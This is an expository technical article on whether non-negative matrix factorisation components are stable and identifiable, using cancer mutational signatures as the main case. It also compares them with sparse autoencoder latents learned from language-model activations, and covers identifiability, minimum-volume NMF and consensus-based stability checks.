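# Are interpretable components of a non-negative matrix factorisation stable? Evidence from cancer mutational signatures, compared with features learned from neural networks

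## Matrix factorisation, mutational signatures and sparse autoencoders

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a sum of a few patterns, called components. It is popular because the components often look meaningful. In cancer genomics, where the tables hold counts of DNA mutations, some components match the damage that ultraviolet light or tobacco smoke does to DNA, and biologists read others as traces of processes nobody has yet identified. But the fit usually starts from random numbers, and someone has to choose the number of components beforehand, so a component that looks meaningful may not reappear when the fit is repeated or one more component is added.

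Early work on mutational signatures found different numbers of components in the same tumours when the method changed. Nik-Zainal, Alexandrov and colleagues (2012), in *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers*, found five components in the tumours' mutations and labelled them A to E. Eight months later, many of the same researchers analysed the same 21 tumours with a revised procedure and found four. Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013), in *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, explain that the missing component was C, which resembled D, and that the new fit had apparently merged most of C into D's counterpart. They attribute this to the sample size, arguing that 21 tumours were too few to identify the fifth component reliably.

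The same worry applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE breaks the internal activity of a neural network, such as a language model, into a large dictionary of patterns, which researchers try to interpret as concepts that the network represents. The algebra is similar enough to NMF that the cancer researchers' checks might also work for SAEs.

### The factorisation

Write the data as a table V, with one row for each thing counted and one column for each sample. NMF looks for two smaller tables, W and H, such that

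V ≈ WH, with every entry of W and H zero or positive.

If V has n rows and m columns, W is n × k and H is k × m. The columns of W are the components. The analyst sets their number, the rank k, before fitting, and choosing it well is a separate problem. In *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Lee and Seung read the equation one column at a time, so that each sample is a weighted sum of components, with the weights in the matching column of H. They argue that a few components can reconstruct many samples well only if those components capture structure in the data.

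People trust NMF components because they are non-negative. NMF patterns can only add up, whereas principal component analysis, an older way of summarising a table, allows negative entries, so its patterns can cancel one another and a single pattern may not correspond to anything identifiable. In 1999 Lee and Seung fitted 49 components to 2,429 small photographs of faces. The NMF components looked like mouths, noses and other parts, while those from principal component analysis resembled distorted whole faces. Much of the belief that non-negative parts are interpretable comes from those pictures, and Nik-Zainal and colleagues cite them when explaining why they chose NMF for mutations. However, Lee and Seung warned that the method would not find parts in every collection of images, and they did not claim that non-negativity was enough on its own.

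To run the fit one needs a measure of how far WH is from V. One option is squared error, the sum of (Vᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)² over all cells. The other common option is the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(V‖WH) = Σᵢⱼ [ Vᵢⱼ log( Vᵢⱼ / (WH)ᵢⱼ ) − Vᵢⱼ + (WH)ᵢⱼ ]

D is zero when WH reproduces V exactly and positive otherwise. It suits counts because of its link to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent rare events, as Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004) point out in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*. If each Vᵢⱼ is a Poisson count with mean (WH)ᵢⱼ, the log-likelihood of the whole table is the sum of Vᵢⱼ log (WH)ᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ, plus terms that do not involve W or H. D contains the same expression with its sign flipped, so minimising D means finding the W and H that make the observed counts most probable.

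The divergence penalises an error of a given size less when the expected count is large. Suppose the model predicts 4 mutations in one cell and the data have 8, while in another it predicts 1,000 and the data have 1,004. The squared error is 16 in both, but the divergence is about 1.55 in the first and 0.008 in the second. This is sensible, since a Poisson count with mean 1,000 typically differs from its mean by about 32 by chance. The choice between divergence and squared error can change the result. On a set of childhood brain tumours whose subtypes were already known, Brunet and colleagues found that the divergence version identified a subtype that the squared-error version missed.

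Lee and Seung's algorithm updates W and H in turn by multiplication. For the divergence, the rule for H divides each observed count in a sample by the count that the current fit predicts, then averages these ratios over the rows, giving most weight to rows where the component is large. It multiplies the amount of that component in the sample by this average. If the fit predicts too few counts where the component is large, the average is above 1 and the amount increases. If it predicts too many, the amount decreases. The rule for W does the same with samples in place of rows. Multiplying by a non-negative number cannot make a positive entry negative, so W and H stay non-negative. Lee and Seung also proved that no step makes the fit worse.

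Their proof does not guarantee the best possible fit, because the objective is convex in W when H is fixed, and in H when W is fixed, but not in both together. It can therefore have several local minima, and the result depends on the starting values. The components also cannot all start out equal, because identical components with identical amounts get identical updates and never separate. Researchers usually start with random numbers in W and H, and Brunet and colleagues say that runs may or may not converge to the same solution. Gaujoux and Seoighe (2010), in *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization*, describe the general procedure as running several random starts and keeping the factorisation with the lowest error. They also list non-random starting rules, which compute W and H from the data so that one run is enough. A fixed rule makes the result repeatable but does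 not remove the other local minima.

### The mutation table

A cell accumulates mutations throughout life, and a tumour that grows from it inherits them. Most of these mutations did not help cause the cancer, so selection has barely changed their pattern. The tumour's full set of mutations is therefore a fairly good record of the processes that damaged the DNA or failed to repair it.

NMF needs each tumour's list of mutations as a column of counts. The simplest mutations swap one base for another. DNA has two complementary strands, so a C that turns into an A on one strand is also a G that turns into a T on the other. By convention, researchers name the change after the C or T of the pair, which leaves six substitutions: C>A, C>G, C>T, T>A, T>C and T>G. Many mutational processes favour particular neighbouring bases, so the classification also records the base on either side. There are four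 possible bases on each side, which gives 16 contexts for each substitution and 96 mutation types in total. The input table for NMF has a row for each mutation type and a column for each tumour.

A mutational signature is a component of this table, scaled so that its 96 entries sum to 1. Each entry is then the probability that a mutation from the signature's source is of the corresponding type. With this scaling, each entry of H is an exposure, the number of mutations in one tumour that the fit attributes to one signature.

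Here is a small example with invented numbers, which ignores the neighbouring bases and so has only six rows.

| Substitution | Signature P | Signature Q | 1,000 mutations from P | 600 mutations from Q | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C>A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| C>G | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| C>T | 0.60 | 0.10 | 600 | 60 | 660 |
| T>A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| T>C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 150 | 60 | 210 |
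| T>G | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Sequencing reveals only the last column. Alexandrov and colleagues give a similar example in which three signatures contribute 1,000, 1,500 and 750 mutations, and noise adds 65. The resulting total does not obviously resemble any of the three signatures.

If P and Q are already in a catalogue, the exposures are easy to find. Refitting keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each signature that best rebuild the tumour's column. Starting from a guess of 800 mutations from each signature, one step of the multiplicative rule gives about 870 from P and 730 from Q, and further steps approach 1,000 and 600. Refitting with a whole catalogue risks using signatures that are absent from the tumour. Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, refit by non-negative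 least squares, which minimises squared error. Their tool adds and removes signatures one at a time and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than a set margin.

De novo extraction has to find W as well, which it can't do from a single tumour, because one signature identical to the tumour's own profile, with an exposure of 1,600, would fit perfectly. It needs many tumours with different mixtures of signatures. Alexandrov and colleagues compare the task to separating the conversations at a party using several microphones, each of which picks up every conversation at a different loudness. The number of tumours needed grows quickly with the number of signatures. In their simulations, 100 genomes were enough to extract 15 signatures, but 20 signatures took at least 200. Signatures responsible for less than 5% of the mutations were hard to detect.

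A mutational signature is a pattern of mutations whose amounts rise and fall together across the tumours studied, and it may come from one process or several. Tobacco smoke, for example, contains some 60 chemicals that damage DNA, perhaps each in its own way. If every smoker in a study smoked the same brand, the mixture would never vary, and the factorisation would return one signature for all the chemicals.

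Researchers soon extended the method from breast cancer to cancer in general. *Signatures of mutational processes in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, August 2013) applied it to 4.9 million mutations from 7,042 tumours of 30 types and reported 21 validated signatures. Some have sharp peaks, such as Signature 10, which puts most of its weight on one or two of the 96 mutation types. Signature 3 is spread almost evenly across all 96, and flat signatures like it cause many of the problems described later. One signature was reported in two versions, 1A and 1B, which almost never appeared in the same type of cancer. The researchers thought that both probably came from one process, which the method had separated from other processes less cleanly in some cancers than in others.

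The list has since grown. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* reports 49 single-base signatures from 4,645 whole genomes and 19,184 exomes (the protein-coding part of the genome), and says the larger dataset helped both to find new signatures and to split older ones. COSMIC, the reference catalogue that most researchers refit against, now holds well over 100 signatures, according to *Mutational signatures in hematological malignancies* (Sartori, Pontes and colleagues, 2026).

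### Comparing two components

To decide whether a component has come back, one needs a measure of sameness. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² )

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For P and Q in the table above, the products of matching entries sum to 0.14, and the sums of squares are 0.40 and 0.305. The cosine is therefore 0.14 / √(0.40 × 0.305), or about 0.40.

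Cosine similarities between signatures tend to be high. Islam and colleagues note that two random non-negative vectors have an average cosine of 0.75, and they require at least 0.90 to match an extracted signature to a true one. Flatness also raises the score. A signature with one sixth in every row scores 0.65 with P and 0.74 with Q, although P and Q score only 0.40 with each other. A mixture can score highly with one of its components, as the tumour's column does with P (0.93), although three-eighths of its mutations come from Q. The figures would differ with 96 rows, but an extracted signature can still have a high cosine with a true one despite substantial contamination from another.

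### Sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes information from layer to layer as activation vectors, which are lists of numbers. Single positions often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the vector has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network can do this by giving features overlapping directions. Reading one feature then also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. If few features are active at once, this interference is rare enough for a suitable decoder to suppress. In theory, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a vector whose length is nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can work with a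 length proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

An SAE is an attempt to recover such features from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from the code. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, and with the decoder matrix written as W to keep the parallel with NMF, the two steps are

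z = ReLU( E(x − b) + c )

x̂ = Wz + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, b and c are vectors of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that latent is active. A feature is the concept that a researcher thinks a latent represents.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over a very large number of activation vectors to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping only a few entries of z active. Two ways of enforcing this sparsity are common. The L1 rule adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z, to the squared error, and a larger λ gives sparser codes. However, the penalty pulls every active entry towards zero, including those that should be large. Instead of adding a penalty, the TopK rule keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and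 sets the rest to zero. With two entries allowed, (5, 2, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (5, 2, 0, 0). Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 version at the same level of sparsity.

If the columns of X are activation vectors and the columns of Z are their codes, then X ≈ WZ, apart from the offset b. The latents correspond to the signatures, and the codes to the exposures.

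A signature analysis, however, has 96 rows and at most a few dozen components, whereas an SAE usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an SAE with 8,192 latents for 512-dimensional activations in a small language model, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In NMF, having few components does much to constrain the solution, because a handful of patterns cannot reconstruct a large table unless they match something in it. Thousands of SAE directions can reconstruct the same 512-dimensional vector in endlessly many ways, so the sparsity constraint has to select among them. Even sparsity can fail in principle, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary with one latent active at a time would reconstruct everything perfectly but have no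 structure.

In an SAE, only the codes are non-negative. The decoder directions can have negative entries, so two active latents can partly cancel, which NMF rules out. The argument from the faces therefore does not apply to SAE latents, which are presumably readable because of sparsity instead. Latents also have lower cosine similarities by chance than signatures do, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. A cosine of 0.75 would be a striking match between two latents, even though it is the level expected by chance for two signatures.

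Signature refitting and SAEs also compute coefficients differently. Refitting solves a new optimisation problem for each tumour, whereas an SAE's encoder applies one learned formula to every activation vector. Two training runs could therefore learn the same direction for a latent but differ in when it is active. Some latents are "dead", meaning they are never active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents went dead during training without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when countermeasures were used.

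A latent that looks sensible is weak evidence by itself that training has found something. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

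## Why a good fit does not single out one set of components

When NMF runs return different components, there are three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

One run may have stopped at a poor local minimum. Its reconstruction error is then higher than the best run's, so researchers can discard it. Finding the best possible fit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every table, but in practice a few random starts often seem to be enough. Laursen (2024), in *Non-negative matrix factorization for cancer genomics*, tested this on the 21 breast cancers described earlier and on 24 lung cancers, and found that the lowest divergence soon stopped falling as the number of starts grew.

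Several factorisations may also fit the data equally well. Neither comparing their errors nor using a better optimiser would then help to choose between them.

The last cause is noise in the mutation counts, which are partly random. If the same mutational processes ran again, they would produce a slightly different table with a slightly different best fit. Noise matters when researchers compare fits to different data, such as resampled counts. Sequencing tumours with more mutations reduces the noise, but a table can still have several equally good factorisations.

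### Equally good factorisations

Take any invertible k × k matrix Q. (This is the usual letter for it, and it has nothing to do with signature Q in the earlier table.) Then

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The columns of WQ are new components, each a weighted combination of the old ones, and Q⁻¹H holds the new exposures. The product is the same, so the fit is the same by any measure. NMF rules out only those Qs that put a negative number in WQ or Q⁻¹H. Some of the remaining Qs merely reorder or rescale the components, which is harmless. If no others remain, the factorisation is identifiable, in the definition that Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, give.

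This example has three mutation types and two true signatures, A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). A contributes between 30% and 70% of the mutations in every tumour, with some tumours at each extreme, and there is no noise. The table shows three pairs of signatures and the exposures they give for two tumours of 1,000 mutations each.

| Pair | Signatures | Exposures, tumour with counts (450, 300, 250) | Exposures, tumour with counts (300, 300, 400) |
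|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 700 and 300 | 400 and 600 |
| Wide | (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 643 and 357 | 429 and 571 |
| Tight | (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.3, 0.45) | 1,000 and 0 | 250 and 750 |

Apart from rounding, every row exactly reproduces both tumours and every other tumour in the set. But a biologist would wrongly conclude from the wide pair that one process never causes the third type of mutation, and from the tight pair that one process left no mutations in the first tumour.

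The wide pair's first signature is 1.2A − 0.2B. Subtracting any more of B would make the signature's third entry negative. The tight pair's first signature is 0.7A + 0.3B, and adding any more of B would require a negative exposure in the tumours where B is scarcest. Every pair between these two also works, so there are infinitely many solutions. The first entry can be anything from 0.45 to 0.7 in the first signature and anything from 0 to 0.25 in the second.

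Cosine similarity would hardly reveal the problem. The true signatures have a cosine of 0.99 with their counterparts in the wide pair and 0.95 with those in the tight pair, so both wrong pairs pass the 0.90 threshold that Islam and colleagues use for a match. The wide and tight versions have a cosine of only 0.89 with each other, so two runs could each match the true signatures but not each other.

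Geometrically, if each mutation type is an axis, a tumour is a point and a signature is a direction from the origin. The non-negative combinations of the signatures fill a cone whose edges are the signatures. An exact factorisation is a cone with k edges that contains every tumour and stays inside the region where all coordinates are non-negative. In the example, the cone is a flat wedge. The edges of the wide pair lie on the boundary of the non-negative region, and those of the tight pair pass through the outermost tumours. The true edges lie somewhere between these limits, but the data do not determine where.

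*Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal* (Jin, Gulhan and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing with simulated tumours. Three NMF runs on the same data, each started from different random values, produced different cones, and none recovered the true signatures accurately.

### When there is only one solution

A factorisation is unique if the cone generated by the columns of W can neither widen nor narrow. Zeros in W stop it from widening, and zeros in H stop it from narrowing.

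The oldest condition of this kind is separability, which David Donoho and Victoria Stodden introduced to the NMF literature in 2003. The exposures are separable if, for every signature, some tumour's mutations all come from that signature. The signatures are separable if each has a mutation type that no other signature produces. Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorisation is unique when both conditions hold, but Laursen notes that real data rarely meet both, since most samples are mixtures. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, also call this requirement too strong for most data sets. They give weaker conditions under which some components are unique even when others are not, so it can make sense to trust part of a factorisation.

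The "sufficiently scattered" condition is less demanding than separability. With three signatures, each tumour can be plotted inside a triangle according to its mixture, where the corners represent tumours with only one signature. Separability requires a tumour at each corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires the shape enclosed by the tumours to contain the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle, with a technical condition to exclude borderline cases. No tumour has to be pure, but some must lie on each side of the triangle, meaning they lack one signature completely. In general, each signature must be absent from at least k − 1 tumours, according to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025). With only two signatures, the triangle becomes a line and the condition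 is the same as separability, so the example above fails both.

*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) explains that NMF without noise has one solution if both the signatures and the exposures are sufficiently scattered and the rank k equals the rank of the data matrix. The scattering condition is hard to use as a test because it applies to the true signatures and exposures, which are unknown, and checking it is NP-hard even for a known matrix. However, Fu and colleagues report that random matrices with k − 1 zeros per column almost always satisfy it.

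Flat signatures are a particular problem for plain NMF. Let F be a signature with no zero entries and S any other signature. For a small enough ε, the signature

F′ = (1 + ε)F − εS

is still non-negative and still sums to 1. A tumour with h mutations from F can be rebuilt with h/(1 + ε) from F′ and an extra εh/(1 + ε) from S. Those exposures are never negative, whatever the mixture. So even a data set with a pure tumour for every signature leaves NMF free to remove some of S from F, and the loss is greatest at the mutation types where S is large. In the example, taking ε = 0.2 turns A into the wide pair's first signature.

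Jin and colleagues found this distortion in a simulation with four COSMIC signatures, SBS3, SBS8, SBS12 and SBS23. NMF recovered SBS8, SBS12 and SBS23 accurately, but its version of SBS3, which is flat, was too low at the mutation types where the other three are high. When they matched the distorted version to the COSMIC catalogue, the best combination included SBS39, which was not in the data. A researcher who did not know the true signatures might have reported either a new signature or a mixture involving SBS39.

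### Minimum-volume NMF

One way to deal with the gap is to add a rule for choosing within it. Minimum-volume NMF prefers the narrowest cone that still fits. The idea comes from remote sensing, where researchers separate the light reflected by different materials on the ground, and Jin and colleagues brought it to mutational signatures in their software, MuSiCal. It minimises

D(V‖WH) + λ log det(WᵀW + δI)

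where D is the divergence from the previous section and I is the identity matrix. The determinant of WᵀW is a squared volume. For two signatures it is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, which is 0.328 for the wide pair in the example, 0.168 for the true pair and 0.027 for the tight pair. The constant δ, which MuSiCal sets to 1, keeps the logarithm finite if the signatures become linearly dependent.

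The parameter λ sets the weight given to small volume relative to good fit. MuSiCal tries a range of values and keeps the largest one whose reconstruction error is not significantly worse than with almost no penalty. This safeguard does not help in the example because the tight pair fits perfectly, so minimum-volume NMF returns it instead of the true pair.

Minimum-volume NMF fails here because no tumour in the example is nearly pure. The method assumes that the tightest cone around the tumours is the true one, which requires tumours that lie close enough to the true cone's edges. If the example included one tumour with only A and another with only B, the tight pair would be the true pair. Minimum-volume NMF would then find it, but plain NMF could still move towards the wide pair.

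Other rules have their own assumptions. *Bayesian Probit Multi-Study Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Mutational Signatures*, a 2025 paper on extracting signatures from several studies at once, leaves identifiability unresolved and suggests a "repulsive" prior that discourages signatures from being close together. In the example, this prior would favour the wide pair, which is wrong in the opposite direction.

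Minimum-volume NMF has the advantage of requiring much less from the signatures. *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF* (Leplat, Gillis and Ang, 2019), whose algorithm MuSiCal follows, proves that without noise the method recovers the true factors if the exposures are sufficiently scattered. The signatures only have to be linearly independent, so they can be completely flat. (An SAE's dictionary usually has too many latents to meet even that requirement.) Fu and colleagues illustrate the difference with noise-free random data in which 35% of the true exposures are zero. With ten components and no zeros in W, plain NMF estimated the exposures with a mean squared error of 0.041, compared with about 0.00000001 for volume minimisation. When 35% of the entries of W were also zero, plain NMF's error fell to 0.0005.

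Jin and colleagues compared minimum-volume NMF with plain NMF on simulated tumours. They simulated 20 data sets for each of 32 tumour types, using the COSMIC signatures previously found in that type. Each data set had 200 tumours with an average of 5,000 mutations each, and both methods were given the correct number of signatures. The cosine error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between an extracted signature and the true one. Averaged over the signatures in a tumour type, this error was 67% to 98% lower with minimum-volume NMF than with plain NMF. Flat signatures improved most. Plain NMF did better on some signatures with a few sharp peaks, but both methods had errors far below 0.001 on those.

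These simulations suit the method's assumption very well. Jin and colleagues drew the exposures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, and set its concentration parameter to 0.1, which makes most tumours very lopsided. With two signatures, about 64% of tumours would get at least 99% of their mutations from a single signature, and only about 7% would fall in the 30% to 70% range of the example. Jin and colleagues chose 0.1 because it is typical of exposures in the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes (PCAWG), a collection of more than 2,600 sequenced tumours. But those exposures are estimates from earlier signature analyses, some of which Jin and colleagues argue are wrong, so they are not independent evidence that real tumours are so lopsided.

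A process that runs in every cell throughout life would be especially hard to separate from the others, because every tumour would carry its signature. The tightest cone would then mix some of that signature into the others. SBS1 and SBS5, which researchers call clock-like, are plausible cases. Jin and colleagues found that their analysis seemed to assign too much SBS5, and suggested that the catalogue's version is inaccurate or combines several processes. Insufficient scattering could produce such errors, though their analysis does not show that it did.

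They also ran a more realistic test, which used PCAWG's estimated exposures instead of random ones and let each program choose the number of signatures. They matched the extracted signatures to COSMIC and scored the matches by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method finds every true signature and no false ones. MuSiCal scored 0.929 on average, and SigProfilerExtractor, Islam and colleagues' program, scored 0.893. Part of this smaller gain came from choosing the number of signatures better. In simulated melanomas with 13 true signatures, MuSiCal extracted nine components and SigProfilerExtractor extracted three, and most of them were mixtures. Jin and colleagues suspect that this happened because many of the true signatures tend to occur together.

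Noise weakens the theory further. Barbarino and colleagues point out that with any noise at all, minimum-volume NMF can give an answer far from the truth on some data sets with sufficiently scattered exposures. They prove that it is robust if the tumours spread out more than the condition requires, so that they enclose a region larger than the circle in the triangle. The closer the data are to the minimum spread required, the less noise the guarantee allows. As the tumours approach separability, the error bound improves from scaling with the square root of the noise level to scaling with the noise level itself.

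### Finding the whole set of solutions

Researchers can ask how far the signatures could change without affecting the fit, instead of choosing one solution. Chemists have studied the set of solutions that fit equally well, called feasible solutions, since 1971. Their methods handled at most four components, but mutational signature analyses often use between five and 20. Laursen and Asger Hobolth developed a sampling algorithm that works for any number of components.

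It starts from one NMF solution and changes one signature at a time. If the signature is A and the algorithm picks B as its partner, the new version is

(1 − t)A + tB

and the exposures change so that the product WH stays the same. The allowed range of t is easy to calculate. Its lower limit comes from the first entry of the new signature that would become negative, and its upper limit from the tumour in which B has the smallest share compared with A. Starting from the true pair in the example, t can run from −0.2 to 0.3, which are exactly the values that give the wide and tight versions of A.

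The algorithm draws a random value of t, with values near the ends of the range more likely, and makes the change. It then moves to the next signature and picks a new random partner. After many rounds, it records the smallest and largest value that each entry of W and H has taken. It stops when 1,000 further rounds barely widen these ranges. With three components, Laursen and Hobolth got much the same sets as an established method from chemistry. Above four components, they had no other method to compare with, so they do not know how much of the set the algorithm finds.

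For the breast cancers, the signatures could hardly change with five or more components, and the freedom was fairly small even with fewer. For the lung cancers, the set of possible signatures was large and grew with the number of components. Laursen concludes that non-uniqueness is usually a small problem for mutation counts, which contain many low values, but that it can matter, especially when signatures are flat or similar to one another. The analysis may understate the problem because it keeps WH fixed, which excludes factorisations that fit very slightly worse, even though there is little reason to prefer the best fit to these when the counts are noisy.

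In the same work, Laursen and Hobolth fitted three signatures to the breast cancers, generated 100 new tables by adding Poisson noise to the fit, and ran NMF on each. They did this once with new random starting values for every table and once with the same ten sets of starting values throughout. The apparent variability of the signatures depended on the choice of starting values, because new starts reached different parts of the feasible set. Apparent sensitivity to noise may therefore be non-uniqueness, which reusing the same starts can hide.

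New random starts can also miss parts of the feasible set. Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule stops changing the solution once the predicted counts equal the observed ones, because every ratio in the rule is then 1. The result therefore depends on which solution the algorithm reaches first. Laursen and Hobolth found that runs with equally good fits landed more often in some parts of the feasible set than in others. Restarts sometimes do better than their sampler. In an artificial example with six disconnected groups of solutions, 20 random starts reached all six, while the sampler found only three from a single start. Laursen and Hobolth warn, however, that random starts are not guaranteed to reach every group.

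So disagreement between equally good runs is evidence that the factorisation is not unique. Agreement is only weak evidence of uniqueness, because a fixed starting rule or a volume penalty can lead every run to the same solution even when others fit equally well. In the two-signature example, minimum-volume NMF could return the tight pair from every start, so the runs would agree perfectly on the wrong signatures.

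## How agreement between runs is measured

Researchers can check whether repeated NMF runs group the same samples together, or whether they return the same components. The check on samples is older, but runs can group samples the same way even when their components differ a good deal.

### Agreement about samples

Brunet and colleagues designed their check for gene expression data, where the table records how active each gene is in each sample and the aim is to sort tumours into subtypes. In each run, they assign every sample to the component with the largest entry in that sample's column of H. They then build a connectivity matrix with a row and a column for every sample. An entry is 1 if the two samples are assigned to the same component and 0 if they aren't. Components come out in a different order in each run, but this doesn't affect the matrix, which records only whether two samples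 share a component.

The consensus matrix is the average of the connectivity matrices over all runs. Each entry is the fraction of runs that put two samples in the same group. Brunet and colleagues add runs until this matrix stabilises, which typically took 20 to 100 runs in their data.

If all runs agree, the consensus matrix contains only zeros and ones. The cophenetic correlation coefficient reduces this matrix to one number. The calculation uses 1 minus each entry as the distance between two samples. Average-linkage clustering then starts with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between groups is the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other. This gives each pair of samples a second distance, which is the distance between their groups when those groups merged. The coefficient is the Pearson correlation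 between the two sets of distances.

For example, suppose four runs at rank 2 sort samples A, B, C and D into two groups. A and B share a group in every run. C and D share the other group in three runs, but in the fourth D joins A and B, leaving C alone.

| Pairs | Fraction of runs together | Distance | Distance after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
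| A and D, B and D | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| A and C, B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.875 |

The clustering merges A with B at a distance of 0, then C with D at 0.25, then the two groups at 0.875, the average of 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. Over the six pairs, the two sets of distances have a correlation of about 0.96, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though one run in four put D in a different group.

More disagreement can raise the coefficient. Suppose only two of the four runs group A with B and C with D, while D joins A and B in the third run and C does so instead in the fourth. The distance is now 0 for A and B, 0.5 for C and D, and 0.75 for the other four pairs. Average linkage reproduces these distances exactly, so the coefficient is 1. This is an exception to Brunet and colleagues' statement that the coefficient falls below 1 when the entries are scattered between 0 and 1. The coefficient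 measures how well a tree can represent the distances, and some patterns of disagreement fit a tree perfectly. Counting the pairs that share a group in some runs but not in others measures disagreement more directly. The count is three out of six pairs in the first example and five out of six in the second.

Brunet and colleagues plot the coefficient against the rank and look for ranks where it begins to fall, rather than relying on its absolute value. They also inspect the consensus matrix as a coloured grid.

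### Brunet's experiments

Brunet and colleagues' first data set had 38 bone marrow samples from patients with acute leukaemia. Eleven were myeloid and 27 were lymphoblastic, of which 19 were B-cell and eight were T-cell cases. They used the 5,000 most variable genes and ran NMF 50 times at each rank from 2 to 5.

At rank 2, every run separated the myeloid from the lymphoblastic samples, except that two lymphoblastic samples were always grouped with the myeloid ones. Most other methods also misplace these two, and the original diagnosis may have been wrong. At rank 3, the lymphoblastic group split into B-cell and T-cell groups, with two B-cell samples misplaced. At rank 4, the B-cell group split into one group of 11 and another of seven with a single myeloid sample. Brunet and colleagues count this fourth class as robust but say its biological meaning is unclear. At rank 5, the runs agreed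 less. When Gaujoux and Seoighe repeated the analysis with their own software, the coefficient was exactly 1 at rank 2, a little lower at ranks 3 and 4, and much lower at rank 5.

The check has limits even where it works well. Ranks 2 and 3 gave reproducible groups that match known diseases, but the fourth class, found at rank 4, is also reproducible and does not match anything known. It may be a real subtype or just a reproducible way of dividing the B-cell samples, and more random starts would not show which.

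The consensus matrix is most useful when runs disagree in a systematic way. Brunet and colleagues applied self-organising maps, an older clustering method that also starts from random values, to the same leukaemia samples. With two groups, about 70% of the runs separated myeloid from lymphoblastic samples, and about 30% separated the B-cell samples from everything else. The consensus matrix showed both patterns superimposed, while a single run would have shown only one.

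Their second data set had 34 medulloblastomas (childhood brain tumours), of which 25 looked classic and nine desmoplastic under the microscope. The runs agreed well at ranks 2, 3 and 5 but poorly at rank 4, and agreement fell steeply above 5. At rank 5, seven of the nine desmoplastic tumours were in one group, which contained almost no other tumours. Neither hierarchical clustering nor self-organising maps with two to eight groups had isolated the desmoplastic tumours. Agreement therefore does not have to fall steadily as the rank rises, and an analyst who stopped raising the rank when agreement first dropped would have missed the desmoplastic group.

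### Problems with grouping samples

The largest-component rule is reasonable if each sample belongs to one type, but a tumour's mutations nearly always come from several processes, and the rule ignores their proportions. Suppose a tumour has 1,000 mutations, all attributed to signatures A and B. If one run attributes 510 to A and another attributes 490, the tumour changes group although the two runs almost agree, whereas it stays in the same group if the runs attribute 900 and 510, a much larger difference. A signature that contributes a fifth of the mutations in every tumour but is never the largest has no group, so it could differ from run to run without affecting the consensus matrix much.

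In the two-signature example from the discussion of equally good factorisations, the rule gives the same assignments for the true, wide and tight pairs of signatures. It assigns a tumour to the first signature when A contributes more than half of its mutations, and to the second when B does. A mixture of runs that returned all three pairs would therefore give a consensus matrix of zeros and ones and a coefficient of 1, even though the signatures and exposures differ considerably between the pairs.

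The scale of the components also matters, because doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H can change which component has the largest weight in a sample without changing the fit. For mutational signatures, the convention that each signature's entries sum to 1 removes this ambiguity.

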